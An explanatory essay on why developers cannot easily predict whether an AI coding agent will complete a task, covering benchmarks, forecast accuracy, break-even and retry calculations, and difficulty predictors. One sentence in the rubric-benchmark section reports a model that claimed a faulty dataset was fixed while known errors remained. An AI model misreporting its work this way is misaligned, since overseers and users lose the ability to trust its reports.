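# Why it is hard to know in advance which tasks an AI coding assistant can complete, and what failed attempts cost

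## What is delegated to a coding assistant, and what counts as success

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses a large language model to write or change software on a developer's instruction. The most capable assistants are coding agents, which read a project's code, edit files and run commands by themselves until they have a finished change. In this field, a task is one defined piece of software work, such as fixing a reported bug, and an attempt is one run of an agent at a task. The developer usually cannot tell beforehand whether an attempt will succeed, and every attempt uses some of the developer's working time and money for computing either way.

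Misjudging what a coding assistant can do wastes more work now than it did with earlier tools. Early assistants autocompleted the next few lines as the developer typed, and a bad suggestion could be dismissed with a glance and a keystroke. Chat assistants returned whole functions, which the developer had to read, paste in and test, so a bad answer could waste several minutes. Agents now do the pasting and testing as well. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), earlier systems produced isolated snippets, whereas an agent interprets the problem report, explores the repository (the project's full store of code), runs tests and revises its change repeatedly. A developer may come back after an hour to a change that spans many files. If it is wrong, the losses include the whole run and the time it takes to find the fault.

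### One bug report, from instruction to merge

*Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers* (Zíma, October 2022) reports a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's floatformat filter rounds numbers for display. When Zíma requested 20 decimal places, it turned 42.12345678901234567890 into 42.12345678901234400000, because the code converted exact decimal numbers into a format that holds only about 16 significant digits. The bug, which takes one line to fix, later became django-15863, one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects.

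An agent's attempt at such a task begins with an instruction, here the text of the report. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model this instruction along with its own standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the text and sends everything to the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message and control returns to the developer.

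A coding assistant can work with a small set of tools. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, fetching web pages and running shell commands. In their tests of Nemotron-3 and Mistral-Medium-3.5 models, those that were good at shell commands could work effectively with the shell alone, at substantially lower cost.

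Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two attempts at the Django bug that used the same harness with different models. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several rounds of checks and submitted a correct fix after 37 actions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. It failed after 36 actions, so a developer could not have told the two attempts apart from the number of actions alone.

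The table below marks where an attempt of this kind consumes money and time, and what the developer has learned by each point.

| Step | What it costs | What the developer knows about success |
|---|---|---|
| Developer writes the instruction | Developer's time | A guess, based on the task and past experience |
| Agent reads the repository | Tokens and waiting time | Little, unless the developer is watching |
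| Agent reproduces the bug and edits files | Tokens and waiting time | Little, unless the developer is watching |
| Agent runs tests | Tokens, machine time and waiting time | Whether the tests that the agent chose to run pass |
| Agent proposes a change and stops | Nothing further; the bill for the attempt is now fixed | The agent's own account of its work |
| Developer reviews the change | Developer's time | The first independent evidence |
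| Project merges and uses the change | Repair time, if a fault appears | Faults that the review missed |

Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, which are units of text. Because Codex resends the whole history at every step, the total text it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that caching, which reuses earlier computation for the unchanged opening part of the text, keeps the computing work closer to proportional to that length. With or without caching, the developer pays for the attempt before having any independent evidence about the result.

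Failures can also come to light before or after review. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a practitioner's account from the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts the missteps of early-2025 agents by how far their effects reached. Some were obvious before the developer recorded the change in the project's history. Others caused friction for colleagues in the same round of work. A third group made the code harder to maintain and could go unnoticed for weeks or months. The author steered the agents constantly, even in successful sessions, and often discarded their changes.

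The Django fix, which Zíma wrote himself, also caused failures after it was merged. The project had reviewed and merged it ten days after the report. In January 2023, Django's developers had to repair a crash on the value "0.00". They traced the crash to Zíma's fix and classed it as a release blocker, according to Django's *floatformat() crashes on "0.00"* (2023). In Django's *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*, another user traced a second crash to the same change.

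### Tests, rubrics and merging

An attempt succeeds if the change does what the developer asked, but studies need a practical way to test this, and their choice of test affects the result. They usually use hidden automatic tests, a method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) established in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (code changes proposed for review before merging) from 12 Python projects, and kept 2,294 in which the merged change resolved a reported issue and altered the project's tests. Each task has at least one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. The model receives the issue and the code. The attempt succeeds if the model's change applies cleanly and all the tests pass, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

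In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. The scoring rule is still in use, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes, but scores have risen sharply. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Those two figures come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check too little and accept incomplete work. Because these errors can lower or raise the score, it can't be corrected simply, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Hidden tests can also miss bugs in the human fix they accompany. The Django bug's hidden tests come from Zíma's own pull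 request, so an agent that submitted exactly his line would have passed and introduced the same crashes.

Expert rubrics are a stricter alternative. For *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), senior software engineers wrote 60 tasks, 38 of them in private production code, each with a hidden list of criteria. A grader model reads the record of each attempt, inspects and runs the code, and treats test output as evidence rather than as the score. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two highest grades of severity. There are 374 such criteria, about six per task, and more than half concern something other than whether the code works. One task is to correct a typo in a configuration file, and the rubric gives credit for noticing that deploying the correction could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. In another, Claude Opus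 5.5 repaired more of a faulty dataset than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it reported the problem as fixed while known errors remained.

Rubrics involve human judgment, so graders sometimes disagree. On five tasks that two engineers labelled separately, the second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of verdicts about individual criteria. Three candidate model graders agreed with the first engineer on 85% to 86%. GPT-6 Sol, which graded the published results, was not one of those three. Where the three candidates were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. Because one missed criterion can fail an attempt, disagreement over a single criterion can reverse the overall result.

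A third approach is to ask whether maintainers would merge the change. Heiner and colleagues describe FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, in which maintainers of the source projects write the criteria for that judgment. Studies of working projects can use actual merges as the measure of success. A merge is a real decision by people with a stake in the code, but maintainers sometimes reject sound changes because the project's plans have shifted, and sometimes merge faulty ones, as Django did.

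### Why an average does not settle the next case

As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads sudo L7. It tried each of the 60 tasks three times and succeeded in 94 of the 180 attempts (52.2%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed with 50.6%, then Claude Opus 5.5 with 46.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 33.9%. Of the 19 models, 13 passed less than 19%.

A developer with an ordinary mix of tasks should probably expect a success rate higher than 52%, but the benchmark gives no basis for estimating how much higher. The engineers built each task around a place where a frontier model had failed, so the collection leaves out the routine work that agents handle well. The agents also had no web access and could not get questions answered partway through.

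Even with a score from a perfectly representative set of tasks, a developer would not know whether the model can complete a particular task. Suppose every sudo L7 task were equally hard for Fable 5.2, and each attempt had about a 52% chance of success, independent of earlier attempts. The average score would be about 52%, but it would also be about 52% if the model always passed 31 tasks and always failed the other 29. In the first case, three fresh attempts at a task would produce at least one success 89% of the time. In the second, retrying would achieve nothing, so the developer would need to know which kind of task they had.

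Heiner and colleagues use the same two extremes to estimate how uncertain their scores are. If p is the pass rate and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, the variance of a task's pass share over three attempts is about p(1 − p)(1 + 2ρ)/3. If ρ is 0, the 180 attempts are independent, and a 50% score has a margin of error of 7.3 percentage points. If ρ is 1, the second and third attempts add no information, and the margin widens to 12.7 points. The leaderboard publishes no results for individual tasks, so readers cannot tell where a model lies between these extremes.

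Results from repeated attempts elsewhere fall between the two, but closer to all-or-nothing. *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports five attempts by one agent at each of 300 issues. All five succeeded on 37 issues and all five failed on 212. The remaining 51 were mixed-outcome tasks, on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. These counts imply an average solve rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of between 16% and 26%, but the agent solved few individual issues at close to that rate. Five attempts sort the issues only approximately, because the agent would still fail all five 59% of the time on an issue with a true solve rate of 10%.

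A developer needs to know how likely the tool is to be right on the particular task at hand, which Gans (2026) calls local reliability in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The word "jagged" for uneven ability goes back to the "jagged technological frontier" described by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, on a case beyond GPT-4's abilities, 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short overview of how to prompt it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026) documents that he conceded he might have come across the earlier phrase.

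### Measuring a forecast of success

Predictions of local reliability, whether from a developer, a statistical model or the agent itself, can be good in two separate ways. One is ranking, which means giving higher scores to the attempts that will succeed than to those that will fail. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

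Suppose a predictor scores five attempts before they start. Three succeed, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two fail, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The 0.9 is higher than both failing scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are higher than only the 0.3. The success therefore has the higher score in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. A tied pair would count as half.

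Within-task AUC applies the same calculation but compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task. A predictor that has learned only which tasks are hard gives every attempt at a task the same score, so its ordinary AUC can be high while its within-task AUC is exactly 0.5.

The other quality is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a developer gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance of success and eight succeed, the forecasts match the outcomes. If only five succeed, the developer was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten tasks are too few to judge calibration reliably, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer successes about one time in eight.

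A forecast can rank tasks well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking them well. Halving all five scores in the AUC example would change the probabilities but not their order, so the AUC would stay the same. A forecaster who gave every Fable 5.2 attempt on sudo L7 a 52% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but would have an AUC of 0.5. A developer who wants to delegate the three most promising of ten tasks needs only a good ranking, but deciding whether a single task is worth delegating requires a calibrated probability.

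## When delegating a task pays: the break-even calculation

Developers already compare the effort of delegating a task with the effort of doing it themselves. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked when they chose to work without one. Of those who answered, 59% did so when the task would be faster or easier to do themselves, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. A short formula makes this comparison exact, but it leaves out the wish to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which also led 51% to work alone.

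### The rule for one attempt

Suppose a developer lets an agent try a task once, reviews the result, and does the work by hand if the attempt failed. The table lists the quantities that go into the calculation, in minutes of the developer's time. The example values do not come from any study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Doing the task by hand | 120 |
| b | Briefing the agent | 10 |
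| r | Reviewing the result | 20 |
| m | The agent's bill, converted into minutes of the developer's pay | 5 |
| f | Extra time a failure costs, such as working out what went wrong and undoing it | 15 |
| p | Chance that the attempt succeeds | varies |

The developer pays b + r + m whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the developer then spends a further h + f. The expected cost of delegating is therefore

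b + r + m + (1 − p)(h + f).

Delegation pays when this is less than h, which happens when

p > (b + r + m + f) / (h + f).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which in the example is 50/135, or 0.37. If the agent has a 0.5 chance of success, delegating takes 102.5 minutes on average and saves 17.5. At 0.3, it takes 129.5 minutes on average, 9.5 more than not delegating.

Overheads matter most for small tasks. If the briefing, review, bill and loss from a failed attempt were the same, a 40-minute task would need a 0.91 chance of success to break even, and an eight-hour task would need 0.10. A larger task usually takes longer to brief and review, and the agent is less likely to complete it, so the advantage of size is smaller than in this comparison.

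Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, lists the costs of delivering a change as model use, context, tools, the isolated environment the agent runs in, automated tests, review, security checks, rework and incidents. The first five belong in m, review and security checks mostly in r, and rework in f. Bhati also notes that a cheaper model can raise the total if it needs more retries or causes more rework. In the example, one percentage point of success is worth 1.35 minutes, so a model that saves the equivalent of four minutes in fees leaves you slightly worse off if its chance of success is three points lower.

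The time a task would take by hand is also an estimate, because nobody observes it when the task is delegated. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares the dollar cost of correct answers from models and human experts, but had to estimate the experts' cost from the qualifications needed, typical pay and average time per problem.

### What it is worth to know the odds in advance

Now suppose the developer has many such tasks, and the agent has a 0.9 chance of success on half of them and a 0.1 chance on the other half. The average chance is 0.5, which is above break-even, so a developer who cannot tell the halves apart saves time on average by delegating everything, at 102.5 minutes a task. But delegating takes an average of 48.5 minutes for a task in the easier half and 156.5 minutes for one in the harder half, which is 36.5 minutes longer than doing it by hand.

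A developer who can tell the easy tasks from the hard ones delegates the easy half and does the rest by hand. The average time per task falls to (48.5 + 120)/2 = 84.25 minutes. This is 18.25 minutes less than with blind delegation, a slightly larger saving than the 17.5 minutes that blind delegation saves over doing every task by hand.

Predicting imperfectly which tasks the agent can complete saves much less time than predicting perfectly. Suppose the developer sorts the tasks into a promising pile and an unpromising one, and correctly places 80% of the tasks the agent would complete and 80% of those it would fail. The agent would succeed on 74% of the promising pile and 26% of the unpromising one. Delegating only the promising pile takes 95.05 minutes a task on average, 7.45 fewer than delegating everything. If the developer places only 66% of tasks correctly, the agent's success rate on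 the unpromising pile reaches the break-even probability, so sorting saves no time over delegating both piles.

Sorting tasks perfectly into easy and hard gives an AUC of 0.90 here, because easy tasks sometimes fail and hard ones sometimes succeed. Sorting 80% of them correctly gives 0.74. At about 0.63, the sorting is still better than guessing, which gives 0.5, but it no longer changes any decision about whether to delegate.

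Knowing in advance which tasks are easy can also make delegation worthwhile when delegating every task would waste time. If only a fifth of the tasks were easy, the average chance of success would be 0.26, and delegating everything would take an average of 134.9 minutes per task, compared with 120 by hand. Delegating only the easy fifth would reduce the average to 105.7 minutes. Gans derives the same result in a more general model, in which users who can see a tool's local reliability benefit from it even when users who can't see it should refuse the tool.

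In that model, better tools make such knowledge more valuable until using them blindly becomes worthwhile, and less valuable after that. In the example, too, the value of telling the tasks apart peaks at about 24 minutes a task, when roughly a third of them are easy, and falls to 3.65 minutes when nine in ten are. As an agent improves, a developer can therefore stop worrying about a given kind of task, but will face the same uncertainty again with larger ones.

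### Retrying after a failure

A failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard. Of 100 tasks in the half-and-half mixture, the agent fails 50 at the first attempt, of which 5 are easy and 45 are hard. A second attempt at these 50 would succeed on an average of 4.5 easy tasks and 4.5 hard ones, for a success rate of 9 out of 50, or 0.18.

Retrying with the same instruction needs no new briefing, so the break-even probability for the second attempt is (r + m + f)/(h + f) = 40/135, or 0.30. The developer should stop after one failure, because finishing would take an expected 135.7 minutes with a retry, compared with 120 by hand. If every attempt at every task had an independent 0.5 chance of success, the second attempt would still have a 0.5 chance after the first failed, and finishing would take 92.5 minutes on average.

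*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) analyzes the same mixture and proves that allowing retries raises the cost per completed task whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The proof assumes that each task has a fixed chance of success, that attempts at the same task are independent, and that every attempt costs the same. With up to two attempts per task, the cost per completion is 1 + V/Q times the single-attempt cost, where V is the variance of the success chance across tasks and Q is the share of tasks completed within two attempts. In the mixture, V is 0.16 and Q is 0.59, so each completion costs 27% more than with single attempts. If every task had a 0.5 chance of success, V would be zero, and allowing two attempts would complete 75% of tasks at the same cost per completion as single attempts.

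Huang then replayed recorded attempts by GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, which had tried each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times in a harness called OpenHands. One attempt completed 59.7% of tasks, two completed 66.1%, three 68.5% and four 70.0%. The second attempt therefore completed about 16% of the tasks still unfinished, the third 7% and the fourth 5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four attempts would have completed 97%. With one attempt, the agent cost $0.70 per completed task, but each additional task completed by the fourth attempt cost $10.14.

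The same pattern appears outside programming. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts by Pythia, an older family of models, at 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average score across all the problems approached perfect far more slowly, because the models had almost no chance of solving some of them.

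A low chance of success can still be worth taking if automatic tests, rather than a person, check the result. Huang's replay stops when such tests confirm a success, so nobody spends time reviewing failures. If the developer in the example had equally trustworthy tests, a failed retry would cost only the bill, m, and a successful one would save h − r, the work by hand minus the review. Retrying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above m/(h − r) = 5/100, or 0.05, so a chance of 0.18 would be more than enough. However, developers seldom have such tests before the work is done, since tests like SWE-bench's come with the finished human fix.

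Developers can also change the instruction before trying again. In the example, a second briefing takes another 10 minutes and returns the break-even probability to 0.37, so the new instruction has to at least double the 0.18 chance of success. That is plausible if the agent misread the request, but much less so if the task is beyond its abilities.

### Failures that review misses

Developers often miss some failures in review, but the calculation so far assumes they catch them all. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers struggled to tell correct AI output from incorrect output but remained confident in their judgments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

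Let d be the chance that review catches a failure, and L the total later cost of one that it misses, including the repair. A failure then costs, on average,

F = d(h + f) + (1 − d)L,

and delegation pays when

p > 1 − (h − b − r − m)/F.

If review catches 80% of failures and each one it misses later takes up a working day (480 minutes), F is 204 minutes and the break-even probability rises from 0.37 to 0.58. At a 0.5 chance of success, delegating then loses 17 minutes instead of saving 17.5.

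Work done by hand also contains faults, and a fair comparison includes the time lost to them. If 5% of the developer's own changes had a fault that later took 480 minutes to deal with, the expected time for working by hand would be 144 minutes rather than 120, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.51. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a related rule for choosing between two fallible tools, an agent and a chat assistant. To be the better choice, the agent must be more reliable than the chat assistant by at least the extra time and friction it causes, divided by the expected loss from a failure. Under that rule, larger losses strengthen the case for the more reliable tool, even if it's slower. They weaken the case for delegation only when the alternative is a developer who makes fewer mistakes than the agent.

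Knowing the agent's chance of success in advance also helps a developer decide how long to review its work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort raises the chance of catching an error, but with diminishing returns. One form the paper uses for this chance is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the worker's ability to catch errors. If we apply this form to the example and assume that a 20-minute review catches 80% of errors, the optimal review lasts about 33 minutes when the agent has a 0.5 chance of success and about 13 minutes when it has a 0.9 chance.

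In their model, a small difference between workers can produce a large difference in behaviour. For a given kind of task and level of checking, the worker's expected gain is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all of it or none. Getting slightly better at catching errors can switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

The model separates the worker's interests from the employer's because someone else often bears the consequences of a missed failure. If colleagues bore all the later consequences, the developer in the example would count L as zero and find delegation worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.21, while the team would need 0.58. The developer could therefore delegate too much even with an accurate estimate of the agent's ability, and would also gain by reviewing less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026)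 describes a similar pressure across the economy, where automation becomes cheaper and checking becomes more expensive, so businesses use unverified work and let hidden risks build up.

### Working while the agent runs

The rule also charges nothing for the agent's running time, which is correct only if the developer does equally useful work in the meantime. Let t be the running time and w the share of it that the developer loses by waiting, watching or switching between tasks. The break-even probability becomes

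(b + r + m + wt + f) / (h + f).

For a 30-minute run, the break-even chance of success is 0.37 if the developer loses none of that time, 0.48 if they lose half, and 0.59 if they wait throughout. Many developers lose some of it, since 57% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. Watching can help, because an early correction may rescue an attempt or cut short a hopeless one, but it has to raise the chance of success by enough to make up for the time it takes.

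Delegating a task can save working time but delay its completion. Suppose the developer does other work during the agent's 30-minute run and returns as soon as it stops. At a 0.5 chance of success, the developer's working time plus the bill, converted to minutes of pay, averages 102.5 minutes, compared with 120 minutes of work by hand. But the delegated task takes an average of 127.5 minutes to finish. A developer with a deadline needs a chance of success of at least 0.56, because the full running time affects when the task is finished and the bill does not.

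### OpenAI's calculation for professional work

OpenAI has published a version of this calculation with measured quantities. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare AI and human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including software development. The professionals who did the tasks reported taking 404 minutes on average, which the paper values at $361. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, at a cost of $86.

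The expected time under "try 1 time, then fix it" is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the win rate, or how often graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. This is the one-attempt rule with the running time counted in full, but no time for briefing and no extra time for failure. For GPT-5, the break-even win rate calculated from the averages is about 0.28. A second version allows repeated attempts before the professional takes over, and the paper's published figures for it assume no limit on the number of attempts.

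| Model | Win rate | Speed without review or rework | Speed with one try, then fix | Cost saving with one try, then fix | Speed with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× |

The table shows that review and rework take up most of the time these models appear to save. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts, but using it would have made them only 1.12 times as fast overall. The win rate of o4-mini was just above break-even, so it saved almost nothing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

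The calculation assumes that a single review always reaches the right verdict, but human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. It also omits any faults in the professional's own work and, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they judged about 3% of it catastrophic, but their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". A professional who needed only usable work would therefore redo fewer tasks than the formula implies, and would occasionally suffer a loss that the formula omits.

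The calculation assumes that the professional knows only the average chance of success and delegates every task. For a single attempt, the average is enough if success is unrelated to task length. But win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and declined as tasks grew longer, so a disproportionate share of the failures were on the tasks that take longest to redo. This makes the 1.12 figure somewhat too favourable.

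Using an average success rate distorts the result more in the unlimited version, which assumes every attempt at every task has the same 39% chance of success. Suppose instead that GPT-5 had a 68% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, which also averages 39%. Professionals who kept trying until they got an acceptable result would need about 651 minutes a task, and would work at 0.62 times their unaided speed rather than 1.39 times. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing, which their formula leaves out.

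*Management as AI superpower*, a business-school professor's essay on One Useful Thing, repeats the one-attempt calculation for GPT-5.2, whose work matched or beat the experts' 72% of the time. It estimates a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. The averages in *GDPval* give about the same result. Doing the task by hand takes 404 minutes, and subtracting 109 minutes for review and 28% of 404 minutes for redoing failed attempts leaves a saving of 182 minutes. The 72% success rate includes ties, whereas the 39.0% for GPT-5 does not.

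Newer GDPval results do not include a success rate for the formula. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval and gives models Elo ratings, which are based on how they perform against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, but that rating does not measure how often a professional would accept its work. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's benchmark scores.

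## How far the task itself reveals whether an agent will succeed

To use the break-even rule, a developer needs the chance of success on one particular task. The request, the existing code and some idea of how long the work would take by hand are available before an agent starts, and all help predict the outcome. Some of the most accurate predictors in the research also use the finished solution, so it is easy to overestimate how much these three help.

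### Predicting outcomes on 45,769 tasks

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed recorded attempts at 45,769 issue-fixing tasks from 1,553 mostly Python projects. The agent was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model from 2025, running in the OpenHands harness. It made an average of 4.8 attempts per task, each of up to 100 steps, and an attempt succeeded if the final change passed all the repository's tests. The average solve rate was 59.3%, and at least one attempt succeeded on 67.5% of the tasks.

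The researchers described each task with 54 numbers that a program can compute without running any AI model. Thirteen describe the correct patch (the code change that fixes the issue), including how many lines it adds and deletes and how many separate places it edits. Fourteen describe the repository, such as its number of files and the depth of its folders. The other 27 describe the language of the request, such as its length, the nesting of its clauses and how many of its pronouns could refer to more than one thing. The researchers trained XGBoost, a statistical method that combines hundreds of small decision trees, on 80% of the tasks, then used it to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once on each of the remaining 9,154.

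The AUC was 0.863, and the probabilities were well calibrated. Logistic regression, which only adds up the separate effects of the features, reached 0.750, so a lot of the information lies in how the features combine. Predicting the exact solve rate was harder. XGBoost explained 41% of the variation between tasks, and some of the rest is chance, since 17.7% of the tasks had mixed outcomes.

Al-Haque and Johnson then retrained the predictor on parts of the feature set:

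| Features used | Number of features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 13 | 0.846 |
| Repository only | 14 | 0.839 |
| Request only | 27 | 0.599 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| Repository and request | 41 | 0.839 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

SHAP values divide each prediction into a contribution from every feature. By this measure, the three most important features all described the patch: the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate blocks of edits, and the average distance between those blocks. Together they made up 29% of the total contribution, and higher values of each lowered the predicted chance of success. The number of top-level folders in the repository came fourth, and even a modest fix can receive a very low prediction if the repository has many of them. The task with the lowest prediction, 1.3%, needed only a medium-sized patch, but it came from the website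 generator Nikola, which has many top-level folders.

The wording of the request mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. A wording feature was among the five largest contributors to the prediction for 70% of the 575 tasks with predictions near the average, compared with 7% of the hardest tenth of tasks. Even for the medium tasks, the effects were small. For one task in sqlglot, a library that processes database queries, a high density of prepositional phrases reduced the predicted chance of success from about 73% to 68.5%.

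This is weak evidence about the value of clear instructions, because the features measure grammar. A grammatically simple request can still omit a requirement or have two readings that call for different code. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that their features can't distinguish ambiguity that would mislead an agent from ambiguity that the context resolves.

### What a developer has before a solution exists

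The patch features come from the correct solution, which a developer deciding whether to delegate a task does not have. Prediction seems only slightly worse without them, since the repository and request features together still give an AUC of 0.839. But that figure depends on how Al-Haque and Johnson divided their data, because they assigned individual tasks, rather than whole projects, to the training and test sets. The average project contributed 29 tasks, so about 24 went into the training set and the rest into the test set.

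Repository features have much the same values for every task in a project, so they can identify the project. XGBoost could learn that the agent usually succeeds in one project and usually fails in another without learning anything that applies to a third. The random split can't show whether it learned this or a general rule about large or broad repositories. Even a general rule might not apply to another agent. Al-Haque and Johnson note that the importance of folder structure may reflect how this particular agent searches for files.

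The repository features are the same for every task in a project, so they can't help a developer who works in only one project to rank its tasks. They could help the developer decide whether to use an agent there at all, but choosing among tasks would depend on the request. The request features alone gave an AUC of 0.599, which is below the value of about 0.63 at which sorting tasks stopped changing any decision in the earlier half-and-half example.

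Prediction from issue text was also much weaker than 0.863 when Srinivasan and others held out whole repositories. This test removes both the patch and the fingerprint, and either loss could explain a large part of the gap. The missing patch and repository information seems to matter a great deal, because the 0.599 comes from the same tasks and random split as the 0.863. The definition of success may also contribute, because Al-Haque and Johnson predicted whether any of about five attempts would succeed, which depends less on luck than the outcome of a single attempt.

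A developer who knows the code may still be able to guess whether a fix belongs in one function or in a dozen scattered files, and that guess would capture part of what the strongest features measure. It would be least reliable for bugs whose cause nobody has found yet. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest using the guess to look up an agent's score on benchmark tasks of similar structure, instead of its overall score.

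### Estimating a task's difficulty with a language model

Counting pronouns is a crude way to read a request. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had language models assess what each task involves, and combined the assessments with item response theory, the statistical method behind standardized tests such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, and sets the chance of success to

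p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 12% if it is two units lower. The method estimates both ability and difficulty from a table of which agents solved which tasks.

Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the harness, which they call the scaffold. Under their formula, a harness that is better by half a unit would raise a 50% chance of success to 62%. This lets them predict results for new pairings of a familiar model with a familiar harness. On SWE-bench Verified, those predictions had an AUC of 0.930. However, other agents had already tried the tasks, so their difficulty was known.

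A developer's task has no such record, so its difficulty has to be estimated from a description. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task on a fixed list of questions, such as how complex the fix is and how much specialist knowledge it needs. GPT-5.4, running as an agent, explored the repository and rated it too. A linear regression converted the ratings into a difficulty estimate. Ge and colleagues tested these estimates on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a computer terminal) and GSO (making programs run faster), adding one source of information at a time. The table gives the AUC at each stage.

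| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average score only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Agents' actual results on the same tasks | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

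The first row is well above 0.5 because the comparison pools strong and weak agents, and knowing which agents are strong is enough to rank many of the attempts correctly. That knowledge doesn't help a developer who uses a single agent. Because of this pooling, the 0.845 for SWE-bench Verified isn't comparable with Al-Haque and Johnson's 0.863, which concerns one agent.

The third row is closest to what a developer knows before delegating a task. On three of the benchmarks, the problem statement and the repository close about a third of the gap between the agent's average score and the ceiling in the last row, but on GSO they close none of it. Tests add the most on SWE-bench Verified, where they come with the human fix and may reveal something about it. The solution adds the most on GSO, perhaps because a request to make a program faster contains few clues about how hard that will be.

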